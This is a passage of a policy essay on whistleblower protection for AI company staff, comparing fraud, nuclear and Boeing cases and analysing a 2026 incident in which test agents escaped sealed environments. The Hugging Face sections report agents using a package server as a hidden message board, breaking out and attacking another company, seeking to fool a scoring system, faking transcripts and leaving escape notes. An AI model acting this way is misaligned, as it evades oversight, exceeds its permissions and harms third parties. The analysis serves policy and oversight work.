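The researchers would have a stronger claim if they based it on what they said inside OpenAI. The *Wall Street Journal* reports that they campaigned internally to keep AI systems open to inspection, and Balesni says he worked on this with senior executives and the board. If one of them told a superior that Astra's hidden reasoning posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophic loss of control, SB 53 would probably have protected that report. It would also have protected a report that the company had misled the public about its monitoring. A general argument for readable reasoning would be more like a policy disagreement.

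They would still have to connect the internal report to the firing, and their own public statements make this harder. Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI objected to their contact with outsiders. If that was the only reason, OpenAI fired them for something the law doesn't protect. Balesni also makes a wider claim, that the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. That would help more in a lawsuit, but he would need evidence that the contact with outsiders was a pretext.

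Section 980 of the California Labor Code limits employers' demands to see personal accounts and messages, but it allows requests reasonably believed to be relevant to an investigation of misconduct. A company searching an employee's phone for evidence of a leak could therefore also read the employee's conversation with the Attorney General. SB 53 would forbid the company from punishing the employee for that conversation, but the employee would no longer be anonymous.

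The AWPA, as introduced, wouldn't have protected the talks with METR, because its list of recipients also leaves out private evaluators. The amendments that Gitau and colleagues propose for evaluators would protect an evaluator who reports a company, but not an employee who speaks candidly to an evaluator. Congress could protect employees' reports to evaluators that the company has appointed and bound to confidentiality. This limit would avoid most of the risk of protecting disclosures to any group that calls itself a safety organisation.

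Officials have so far asked questions but have not ruled on anything. On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions, due by 13 November, asking what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. Constantin reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. An honest answer could help a court judge whether the company enforces its rules evenly, but members of Congress can't compel one by letter. California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the firings, and the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but those inquiries concern AI incidents and safety practices, not the dismissals.

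### How often do retaliation complaints succeed?

Employees who took Sarbanes-Oxley Act complaints to the Department of Labor seldom won. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by law professor Richard Moberly, examined more than 700 of the department's decisions from the act's first three years. Only 3.6 percent of employees won at the first stage, and 6.5 percent won on appeal. Scholars had praised the law as one of the strongest of its kind, and its burden of proof was favourable to employees, the same one the AWPA would adopt.

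These figures don't mean that 96 percent of the complaints were cases of unpunished retaliation, since some employees surely had weak claims and some with strong ones settle before a decision. But Moberly found that officials had read the law's protections strictly, and sometimes misapplied them, to employees' disadvantage. The mass dismissal of early cases, many brought by employees of private subsidiaries, also suggests a strict reading. A lenient burden of proof doesn't help employees whose cases end before anyone examines why they were fired.

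Companies' ability to end a case early should worry AI employees more than the win rate itself. SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee, its threshold of 50 victims, and the AWPA's condition about an inadequate response all give companies ways to do this. Sarbanes-Oxley's unclear coverage of subsidiaries' employees did the same, and Congress took eight years to fix it.

Complaints also take a long time to resolve. The Department of Labor's inspector general found in 2020 that OSHA took an average of 279 days to close a whistleblower investigation, although Sarbanes-Oxley gives it 60. The AWPA would let employees go to court after 180 days, so many could sue before OSHA had finished. Lawsuits are slow too, and the company will probably have released several newer models by the time one ends.

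Prosecutors rarely make up for this. Gitau and colleagues point out that Sarbanes-Oxley made it a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. The provision doesn't cover reports to Congress or warnings about dangers that involve no federal offence.

### Does protection lead more people to report?

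There is decent evidence that people report more when losing their job would cost them less. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied increases in unemployment benefits. States set these benefits, so an increase reduces the financial loss from being fired without changing how dangerous any particular workplace is. After benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with regulators.

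The study measures the effect of money rather than legal rights. It suggests that a whistleblower law will encourage reports if employees believe it will limit their losses. The early Sarbanes-Oxley results gave them little reason to believe that. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI companies, because California's unemployment benefit has long been capped at $450 a week, while the median pay reported by Anthropic's engineers is about $10,700 a week, including equity.

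*Whistleblower Protection* (2020), by Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider, tested legal protection more directly in a laboratory experiment. Participants played employers who could break the rules, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. The experiment compared easily obtained protection, based on what the employee claimed to believe, with stricter protection that depended on facts.

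When protection was easy to qualify for, employees made more reports, both true and false. Unproductive employees had a reason to make false reports, because whistleblowers were harder to fire. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, so employers were less deterred from breaking the rules. Stricter eligibility rules reduced these problems.

Companies could cite this result against a broad AI law, and it deserves some weight because false alarms about models would take up time that California's agencies can't easily spare. But SB 53 and the AWPA require reasonable grounds, which is more than a claimed belief and less than proof. Requiring proof would exclude the tester who has seen a few alarming results and needs someone with more authority to investigate. Participants in a laboratory also risk only small sums over an hour or two, and have no reputation to protect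 among colleagues who will remember a false accusation for years.

Neither study involved AI companies, and no one has published counts of reports from before and after SB 53 that would show whether the law has made a difference.

### Losses that a court can't restore

An AI company might fire a researcher who holds $600,000 of unvested shares, then triple in value during the three years the case lasts. If the researcher had stayed long enough to earn the shares, they would now be worth $1.8 million. A court that awards only lost salary would give the researcher none of this, and one that values the shares on the day of the firing would award $600,000. Even with a clear rule on equity, the court would have to guess how long the researcher would have stayed.

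Someone on an H-1B work visa who loses their job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. The average OSHA investigation in 2020 took more than four times as long. A verdict two years later can award money, but the employee may have moved their family abroad by then.

Reinstatement is awkward in a small field. A safety researcher who wins their job back might return to a team of a dozen people, under the manager they accused, with colleagues who no longer invite them to sensitive meetings. The researcher could sue again over a demotion or lost access, but not because colleagues stopped confiding in them.

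Only a few companies build frontier models, so a researcher who can't return to a former employer has few other places to work. Section 1102.5 bars a new employer from retaliating against an employee for whistleblowing in an earlier job, but it is much harder to prove why a company never called back after an interview. OpenAI has publicly accused three named researchers of mishandling sensitive information. Another developer could hesitate to hire them even if it doubted the accusation, because they would have access to its secrets.

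Some people do well after leaving. Aschenbrenner started an investment firm, and Kokotajlo runs a non-profit that forecasts the future of AI. Neither job gives them the access to OpenAI's unreleased models that they had as employees, so they can no longer give the government the same kind of warning.

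## How often have insiders warned early in other industries?

Employees have exposed about one in six large corporate frauds in the United States, more than auditors, journalists or regulators have. It is harder to say how often insiders speak up before anyone gets hurt, because most studies record who exposed a problem but not whether the harm had already happened. Evidence on early warning comes mainly from safety regulators and individual cases, including some in which employees noticed a danger but told only their colleagues.

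### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and filtered out small companies and weak claims. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who had first revealed the problem. They had 152 cases after excluding frauds that the companies' own governance had uncovered.

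Employees exposed 17 percent of these cases, or about 26. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10.5 percent, and the SEC only 7 percent. The employees' share may be higher, because employees could have secretly tipped off some of the journalists. The researchers also credited only whoever started the exposure. For Enron, they named the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, although the press usually calls Sherron Watkins, an employee, the Enron whistleblower.

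Employees come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while investors have to look for it. Access to inside information made a potential source 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. But this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, and journalists then accounted for almost a quarter of exposures. A government that worries mostly about rare and very large dangers shouldn't assume that insiders have the same advantage in exposing them.

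Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to report fraud. The False Claims Act gives people who report fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers, and healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of healthcare frauds but only 14 percent of frauds in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for differences between industries, although healthcare workers might also report more because they feel a duty to patients. Employees who won False Claims Act cases collected $46.7 million on average. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on retaliation had any effect, but their data ended only two years after Congress passed it.

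A survey of professional fraud investigators found that employees played a somewhat larger role in detecting fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and reports that 55 percent of tips came from employees. Tips led to the detection of 43 percent of the frauds, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026), which suggests that employees' tips exposed roughly 24 percent of all the cases.

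These frauds are mostly thefts from the employer, with a median loss of $104,000, so a manager who hears about one usually wants to stop it. An employee who reports that the company itself is endangering the public can't count on a manager reacting the same way.

Most of this reporting came late. The typical fraud in the ACFE survey had been going on for 12 months before anyone detected it. A late report of fraud still stops the losses from growing and may help victims get money back, but a report about an unsafe plane does much less good after the plane has crashed.

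### The cost of sorting tips

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the 2025 fiscal year and granted awards in 31 enforcement actions, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 870 tips for every action that led to an award, or about 480 if we exclude the roughly 12,000 tips sent by two people.

The ratio understates how useful the tips are. Awards usually go to tips from earlier years, and only cases with more than $1 million in sanctions qualify. A tip can also help investigators without earning an award. A more generous estimate would assume that whistleblowers prompted all 348 enforcement actions that the SEC (2026) filed in fiscal 2026. At the 2025 rate, there would still be more than 40 tips for each action, even excluding the two prolific senders.

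The SEC can manage this because it has a dedicated whistleblower office and long experience of securities fraud. It also has to handle other complaints and referrals, which together with whistleblower tips reached a record 53,753 in fiscal 2025, nearly 19 percent more than the year before, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

Paying for tips doesn't necessarily attract bad ones. An earlier version of the fraud study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), found that rewards under the False Claims Act helped expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits. However, claiming that reward requires filing a lawsuit, usually through a lawyer who will turn down a hopeless case, whereas anyone can send the SEC a tip through its website. An AI agency that accepted reports from the general public would probably get many useless ones, while an agency that heard mainly from a few hundred safety employees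 and evaluators would have far fewer reports to sort.

The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, up from 48 worth about $60 million the year before, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The agency also tries to discourage late reporting, and in fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably.

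### Warnings to the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and many users of radioactive materials, keeps better records of safety warnings than most agencies. It calls an unconfirmed claim of wrongdoing or inadequate practice an "allegation". The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, each typically containing one to three concerns. Over the five years to 2024, the agency substantiated about 22 percent of the concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about materials.

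These rates are far higher than the SEC's, but the two agencies measure different things. The NRC can substantiate a concern without imposing any penalty, let alone one above $1 million. The people who contact it also tend to know the site and its written procedures, and a resident inspector at the plant can often check their concerns in person.

Some allegations aren't early warnings from worried employees. Plant managers acting in their official role reported almost half of the 2024 concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own inspectors raised others. Many of the remaining concerns are about retaliation rather than a technical fault.

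The NRC also watches for sudden increases in allegations, because they can mean that workers have become afraid to raise problems with their managers. NRC (2026) figures show that allegations about the Saint Lucie plant in Florida rose from 4 in 2023 to 21 in 2024. The agency substantiated complaints that people in the plant's operations department were afraid to speak up. Such complaints are useful early warning even when no equipment has failed, because a plant where people hide problems is more likely to have an accident. A separate NRC (2026) table lists nine substantiated allegations about Saint Lucie, received between January 2022 and June 2026, that led to regulatory action.

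We can't tell from this how many accidents the programme has prevented, because a substantiated concern might be about a missing signature, or about a cracked pipe that would never have burst.

The Zimmer nuclear plant in Ohio is a better example of a warning that arrived in time. Thomas Applegate, a private investigator, was looking into timesheet fraud for the utility building the plant when he learned of defective welding. After he told the utility, it ended his assignment, and he went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in early 1980. The NRC investigated and dismissed nearly all of his claims. The Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers, pushed for another investigation, which found that quality control at the site had broken down. The NRC fined the utility $200,000 in November 1981 and ordered a halt to safety-related construction a year later.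 In 1984 the owners decided to convert the nearly finished plant to coal.

The reactor never ran, so its defects couldn't cause a nuclear accident. Nobody can prove that Applegate's warning prevented one, because later inspections might have found the same faults. But the warning led to a second look at a plant whose regulator had been ready to let construction continue.

The NRC stopped the work almost three years after Applegate first contacted it. This was soon enough only because nuclear plants take so long to build. Applegate was also a contractor, so a law with SB 53's definition of a covered employee would not have covered him.

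### Boeing before and after the crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a bad reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Internal messages that came out afterwards, many through a House committee investigation, show that some employees had noticed problems years earlier. The table lists the best-known warnings.

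| Who knew | When | Whom they told | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Boeing engineer, who asked whether one failed sensor could set off MCAS | 2015 | Colleagues, by email | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, who saw MCAS behave erratically in a simulator | November 2016 | Another Boeing pilot, in a chat | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not see the messages until October 2019 |
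| Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, who thought overworked staff were making dangerous mistakes | June 2018 | The head of the 737 programme | He met Pierson but did not pause production |
| Pierson again, after the first crash | December 2018 to February 2019 | Boeing's chief executive, then its board | Production continued |
| Four current or former employees, according to CNN | April 2019 | The FAA's whistleblower hotline | The FAA had already grounded the plane in March |

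No one in the table is known to have warned the FAA before the second crash. Pierson went to government agencies only afterwards. The FAA had authorised some Boeing employees to check the aircraft on its behalf, but the House committee found that several of them had failed to pass on problems to the FAA.

It is unclear whether an earlier call to the FAA would have prevented the crashes. The engineer's question was about the most important flaw, and an FAA specialist who took it seriously might have demanded a second sensor. But it was only a question, so it was natural to ask a colleague. Forkner had seen alarming behaviour, though in a simulator, and he had earlier asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2022 a jury acquitted him of defrauding airlines.

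Pierson gave the most forceful warning, four months before the first crash, but it was about the factory. Investigators put most of the blame on the design of MCAS and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. Pierson maintains that production faults also contributed. If the investigators are right, pausing the assembly line in June 2018 would probably not have prevented either crash, unless the pause had led someone to re-examine the design.

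Knowledge of the problems at Boeing was spread among its employees. One had a question about a sensor, another had a strange simulator session, and a third was worried about tired mechanics. Whistleblower law works best when one person understands the danger well enough to report it. The law was also less clear for Boeing's staff than it should have been, because AIR21, the aviation whistleblower law, originally named airlines and their contractors. Congress didn't expressly add aircraft manufacturers until December 2020.

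### The cases nobody counts

All of these figures cover only frauds that someone exposed. They leave out frauds that everyone kept quiet about and problems that a manager fixed soon after an employee mentioned them. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge both gaps in their data.

Suppose employees know about 100 frauds. They persuade managers to stop 20 before anyone outside hears of them, and they expose another 7 publicly. Journalists, regulators and others expose 33, and the remaining 40 never become public. A researcher would find 40 public cases and credit employees with 7, or 17.5 percent, even though employees stopped or exposed 27 of the 100.

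If managers had instead fixed nothing and 60 frauds had stayed secret, the researcher would see the same 40 public cases and report the same 17.5 percent, but employees would have exposed only 7 of 100 frauds. We can't tell from the published figure which scenario is true.

Safety cases are even harder to judge. Investigators searched Boeing's old emails because two planes had crashed. Other large engineering companies surely have worried emails about products that turned out fine, but nobody has a reason to publish them. If we look only at disasters, we find warnings that managers ignored and conclude that insiders nearly always know about the danger. Looking only at successes like Zimmer is also misleading, because it leaves out the sites where nobody called the regulator.

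The NRC's data are better in one respect, because the agency counts every allegation it receives, including those that prove wrong. But they still leave out workers who said nothing. A fairer test would take problems that inspectors found by chance and check how many employees already knew about them and whether any had told someone. This would identify some of the workers who stayed silent, but it would miss problems that inspectors never found.

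The comparison between healthcare and other industries suffers less from this problem, since it compares who exposed the known cases in each. Employees exposed 41 percent of the known frauds in healthcare and 14 percent in other industries, a gap large enough to make the effect of rewards hard to dismiss altogether. The comparison could still mislead if healthcare frauds without an employee whistleblower were especially likely to stay hidden, because the known cases would then overstate how often healthcare workers speak up.

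### What carries over to AI

The finding that applies best to AI is that employees learn of problems simply by doing their jobs, as AI evaluators do. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC had paid more than 444 whistleblowers over $2.2 billion by mid-2025. AI regulators have fewer other sources of information than the SEC, so a good tip should be more useful to them.

But fraud is relatively easy to report. An accountant knows that a fake invoice is illegal, and investigators can find the invoice. An employee at an AI company may worry about model behaviour that no law addresses and that appears only in some tests. Bullock and Arnold compare this to Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. It wasn't immediately clear whether Napster's practices were legal, and by the time the courts had decided, new services were using slightly different technology. An AI company employee could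 wait just as long to learn whether the practice they reported was illegal.

The NRC's substantiation rates probably wouldn't apply to AI reports either. A nuclear worker can often say that a valve failed a required test, and an inspector can examine the valve. AI evaluators have few agreed limits to compare a result with, and the state and federal offices that receive their reports have no resident inspectors at the companies. An AI agency might be unable to confirm or reject a large share of reports.

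Rewards may also motivate AI staff less. The average SEC award in fiscal 2026 was about $2.4 million, not much more than the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose when he left OpenAI. A few awards are far bigger, but nobody can count on getting one. A reward programme might need very large payments to motivate well-paid AI staff as strongly as the False Claims Act seems to have motivated healthcare workers.

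Boeing is the closest comparison. The danger was in new software, the company did most of the testing, and the regulator relied on what the company told it. The FAA at least had detailed standards for aircraft and the power to ground the plane. But it didn't understand the problem until after two crashes, because the people with early evidence told each other and their managers rather than the FAA. The same could easily happen at an AI company if one team notices that a model behaves oddly in tests, another knows that the monitoring has gaps, and neither tells the government.

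AI insiders would also have less time. The NRC took almost three years to halt construction at Zimmer after Applegate's warning, and the typical fraud in the ACFE survey ran for a year before anyone caught it. A frontier developer can train, test and release a new model in less time than that.

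## How much warning could AI insiders give?

About six weeks before OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. Two more alerts followed before the break-in. No employee is known to have told a government agency about any of this, and it isn't clear that anyone grasped how serious it was. On this evidence, insiders could have given weeks of warning about the weakness in OpenAI's safeguards, but hardly any warning of the attack itself.

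### Where the time goes

Warning time runs from the first visible sign of a danger to the harm. A government can prevent the harm only if five things happen in that period:

1. The danger becomes visible to someone, for example in a test result.
2. Someone understands what it means.
3. That person raises it inside the company.
4. If the company's answer doesn't satisfy them, they decide to report it to the government.
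5. An agency investigates and gets the company to act.

Whistleblower law mostly affects whether employees report, by making reporting less risky for them. It doesn't help employees interpret test results correctly or help agencies respond faster.

### What staff can see, and what they can miss

Staff often see dangerous test results while there is still time to delay a release. A skipped safeguard is easier to report, because an employee can compare what managers did with what the company promised in its published framework. But managers may skip a test only days before a launch. False public statements usually come last, when the model is already on sale or about to be. SB 53 protects reports of false statements more clearly than almost any others, even though these reports tend to give the government the least warning.

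Weak security can be visible for months before anyone exploits it. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes the recent failures at AI companies to faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If this is right, a network engineer with no theory about dangerous AI could have given a useful warning by pointing out that OpenAI's agents all shared one login to a server that could reach the internet.

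Employees are worse at noticing a problem that is spread over thousands of test runs. In a letter to OpenAI, 15 state attorneys general quoted a Reuters story in which four people familiar with the company's training practices said it ran several tests at once, at high speed. The tests produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up, according to the letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The records can also be wrong. Investigators later examined transcripts and found that agents had faked parts of about 7 percent of them, though only on a small scale.

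### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model could hack. The company had trained the research model to be highly persistent and never intended to release it. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a software flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the models as agents in sealed environments, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. The agents could all use one server, called Artifactory, to install software packages. They also used it to leave one another messages and eventually to get out of the sealed environments.

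The table follows the dates in the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to break through the package server, then began leaving notes on it | No one is known to have noticed |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the server | Around this time, an internal team saw some of the notes and some forbidden internet access |
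| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights on the server and probed the internal network | Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that it could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the break-in, took the server offline and blocked the known flaws; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Found another way out and broke into Hugging Face | No one is known to have noticed |
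| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led staff to connect the two incidents on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

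METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with impossible tasks, which required them to use a flaw that nobody could exploit. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without hacking anything. But they assumed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for ways to fool it and attacked Hugging Face largely for clues about how the scoring worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check.

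Even this much took weeks to establish. On 3 August the attorneys general still described the attack as an attempt to steal an answer key. METR's investigators, who had raw transcripts and used about $400,000 of computing credits, corrected one of their misunderstandings only on their third visit to OpenAI. If any employee had known about the hack in mid-July and reported it, they would probably have got the motive wrong. That might not have mattered, because the news that agents were getting onto the internet was alarming enough without an explanation.

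### When an employee could have warned

Someone on the team that saw the forbidden internet access around 26 May had about 46 days to give a warning before agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. A report to California's Attorney General could have been specific and easy to check, and the office could have asked why all the agents shared a login to the package server.

OpenAI removed the shared login from new work in early July, and the agents got out again within days. Fixing one vulnerability in May might therefore have achieved little. Cutting the agents off from the package server, as OpenAI did on 20 July, would have worked much better, but no agency had clear authority to order it.

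The delays add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee who saw the activity on 26 May took 10 days to understand it, waited 14 days for a manager to fix it and spent 7 days finding a lawyer. The report would have reached the Attorney General on 26 June. If the office then took a week to find an expert and another week to get answers from OpenAI, it would have been ready to act on 10 July, the day before the attack. An employee who began this process on 27 June and took just as long would have reported on 28 July, a week after OpenAI told the public.

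On 27 June, the most useful warning would have been an internal one. The responders who investigated that alert knew that agents were using the server as a message board. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. Somebody needed to tell them that this had happened before. SB 53's anonymous channel might have been too slow, since the law requires a company to pass reports to its directors only once a quarter. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

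When the tests resumed on 7 July, only four days remained, too few for any agency to realistically investigate. A call to Hugging Face might have helped more, because the agents were using Hugging Face passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, and the company could have cancelled them. But nobody at OpenAI is known to have realised that Hugging Face was the likely target, even though agents had already used exposed Hugging Face keys in May. SB 53 also wouldn't have protected the caller, because it doesn't cover reports to the company in danger.

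Even a report to the Attorney General might not have been protected, because nothing staff are known to have seen by 7 July pointed clearly to a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. To be protected, the employee would probably have needed evidence of a violation instead.

### How officials found out

The FBI heard about the hack from the victim, Hugging Face. According to the attorneys general, Hugging Face detected and reported the intrusion before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

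People with inside knowledge spoke to a reporter, but only after the harm. The Reuters story, published three days after OpenAI's announcement, described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected and an agent that left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's controls. Ten days later the attorneys general quoted these claims to OpenAI. The information therefore reached 15 state law enforcement offices a month before OpenAI's technical report, but if the sources were employees, neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect them for giving it to a reporter.

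The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely. They also demanded that it not punish anyone for protected whistleblowing or for "reporting any unlawful or harmful activities". That demand covers more than most whistleblower laws do, but a letter can't give an employee a right to sue. The records they wanted preserved included any staff complaints or recommendations about safeguards, which might show whether someone had warned managers before July. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly.

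Congress asked OpenAI for records of the Hugging Face breach and did not get them. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reported that members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee had written to Altman. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar sent a separate list of questions and asked for the agents' logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August, pointing him to its conference talk, its blog post and the published reports on the incident. Casar (2026) called this "insufficient". OpenAI had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, whether staff had disconnected monitoring, or which government agencies it had told. The company has separately told Bloomberg that it was in contact with law enforcement.

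California had stronger legal tools. Its Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). In November the state sued OpenAI, asking a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The lawsuit came four months after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

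An employee could answer many of Casar's questions. Someone who had worked on the May tests could tell an official whether the monitoring was on. Even after an incident, insiders can show officials which questions a company has avoided, and that could prevent another incident.

### The chance that somebody reports

One good report from an informed employee may be enough to warn a government. Suppose that n people know about a danger and that each has the same probability p of reporting it in time, independently of the others. The probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one timely report is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

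Nobody has measured how likely an AI company employee who knows about a problem is to report it, so these figures are invented for illustration. If each person independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is about 55 percent when 40 people know and about 10 percent when five know. Reaching 90 percent would take 114 people.

Better legal protection should raise p, the chance that any one person who knows about a risk reports it, but this helps less when few people know. Doubling p from 2 to 4 percent raises the chance of at least one report from 55 to 80 percent if 40 people know, but only from 10 to 18 percent if five do.

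The formula assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues seldom do. They hold the same company's shares, have signed similar NDAs, and have all heard about the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. If fear keeps all 40 informed people silent at nine companies out of ten, and each of the 40 at the tenth has a 20 percent chance of reporting, the average is still 2 percent per person. But the chance of at least one report at a randomly chosen company falls from 55 percent to 10 percent, about the same as if only five people knew and decided independently.

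People may assume that a colleague will report, so each insider's chance of reporting (p) could fall as the number of insiders (n) rises. Employees can also embolden one another, as they seemed to after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers in 2024, but mainly after someone has already spoken out.

Companies have good reasons to restrict access to their most capable models, since each extra person is another possible source of leaks, but this leaves fewer people who could warn anyone. For example, only "a small number" of OpenAI's staff used the research model that did most of the hacking.

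AI-run research could further reduce n, the number of potential witnesses. When agents write the code, run the experiments and summarise the results, a few people can supervise work that once needed a large team. The agents don't replace the missing witnesses, and Casar notes that none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human. Investigators also need AI help, and METR had to hand much of its analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which one of the investigators wrote for Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too gloomy, but agents better at faking their transcripts would leave staff fewer signs to notice.

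### Objections to relying on insiders

Much of the odd behaviour that models show in tests surely leads to no harm, so a government that invites warnings will get false alarms. The Hugging Face case shows how hard it is to tell these from real ones. If a responder had reported the 27 June alert and an official had called OpenAI on 7 July, the company could truthfully have answered that it had taken the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. The official might well have closed the case a day before the agents got out again.

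A false alarm does much harm only if the agency overreacts. Asking a company for a written explanation takes little effort, and if a second report arrives, the first makes it more credible. The federal nuclear regulator accepts safety concerns even though it substantiates only about a fifth of those about reactors.

Critics can also say that AI staff are prone to speculation. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that his colleagues sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed with him (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). These fears may be justified, and legislators benefit from knowing that people building the technology hold them. But an agency can't investigate them, because they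 don't identify a model, a test or a decision. Several laws already distinguish this kind of warning from a report that AI agents have taken over a server, because they require a danger to be "specific". People who give general warnings may also have specific evidence, so an agency should ask them for it.

Leaks are a more serious worry. The agents found flaws in Artifactory that attackers could also have used against other companies, and a whistleblower who posted the full logs online in June would have helped those attackers. OpenAI sensibly told JFrog, the software's maker, about the flaws in private. An employee could likewise tell an official that agents had taken over the server without explaining how they did it. METR's report is good evidence that a warning can leave out secrets and still be useful. OpenAI let METR quote only 30 raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased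 others. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing from the report, except where noted.

The objection that whistleblowing makes colleagues less candid, which Joshua Achiam raised against the Right to Warn letter, is the hardest to dismiss. Poor communication was already the problem in this incident, since responders knew about the message board and leaders didn't. If on-call staff had also worried that a colleague might send their notes to the Attorney General, they might have written down even less.

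Whistleblower protection would probably add only a little to that worry. Any company that might face a subpoena already has a reason to keep awkward things out of writing. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its internal records because its agents had hacked another company, and California can now seek such records in its lawsuit. Nobody has measured how much candour AI companies would lose if more employees had the right to go to officials, so some caution is reasonable.

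### What insiders add to other sources

Governments could learn most of what they need without whistleblowers if companies had to report near-misses, but companies in the United States generally don't have to. In *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad legal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. These rules may not apply if an agent escapes a test but steals nothing.

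Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and is joining METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he warns that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He mostly proposes duties for companies, including stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks and independent assessments. He is right to start there, because a reporting duty doesn't depend on someone being willing to risk their career, and it applies no matter how few people know about an incident. Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. The bill would probably have covered what responders found on 27 June.

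Even a good reporting law depends on what the company notices and how it classifies what it finds. OpenAI didn't know about the attack between 11 and 19 July, so it couldn't have reported it then. In late June it knew something was wrong, but on-call staff decided the test could go on. An employee who disagreed could have told the government about an event the company didn't consider worth reporting.

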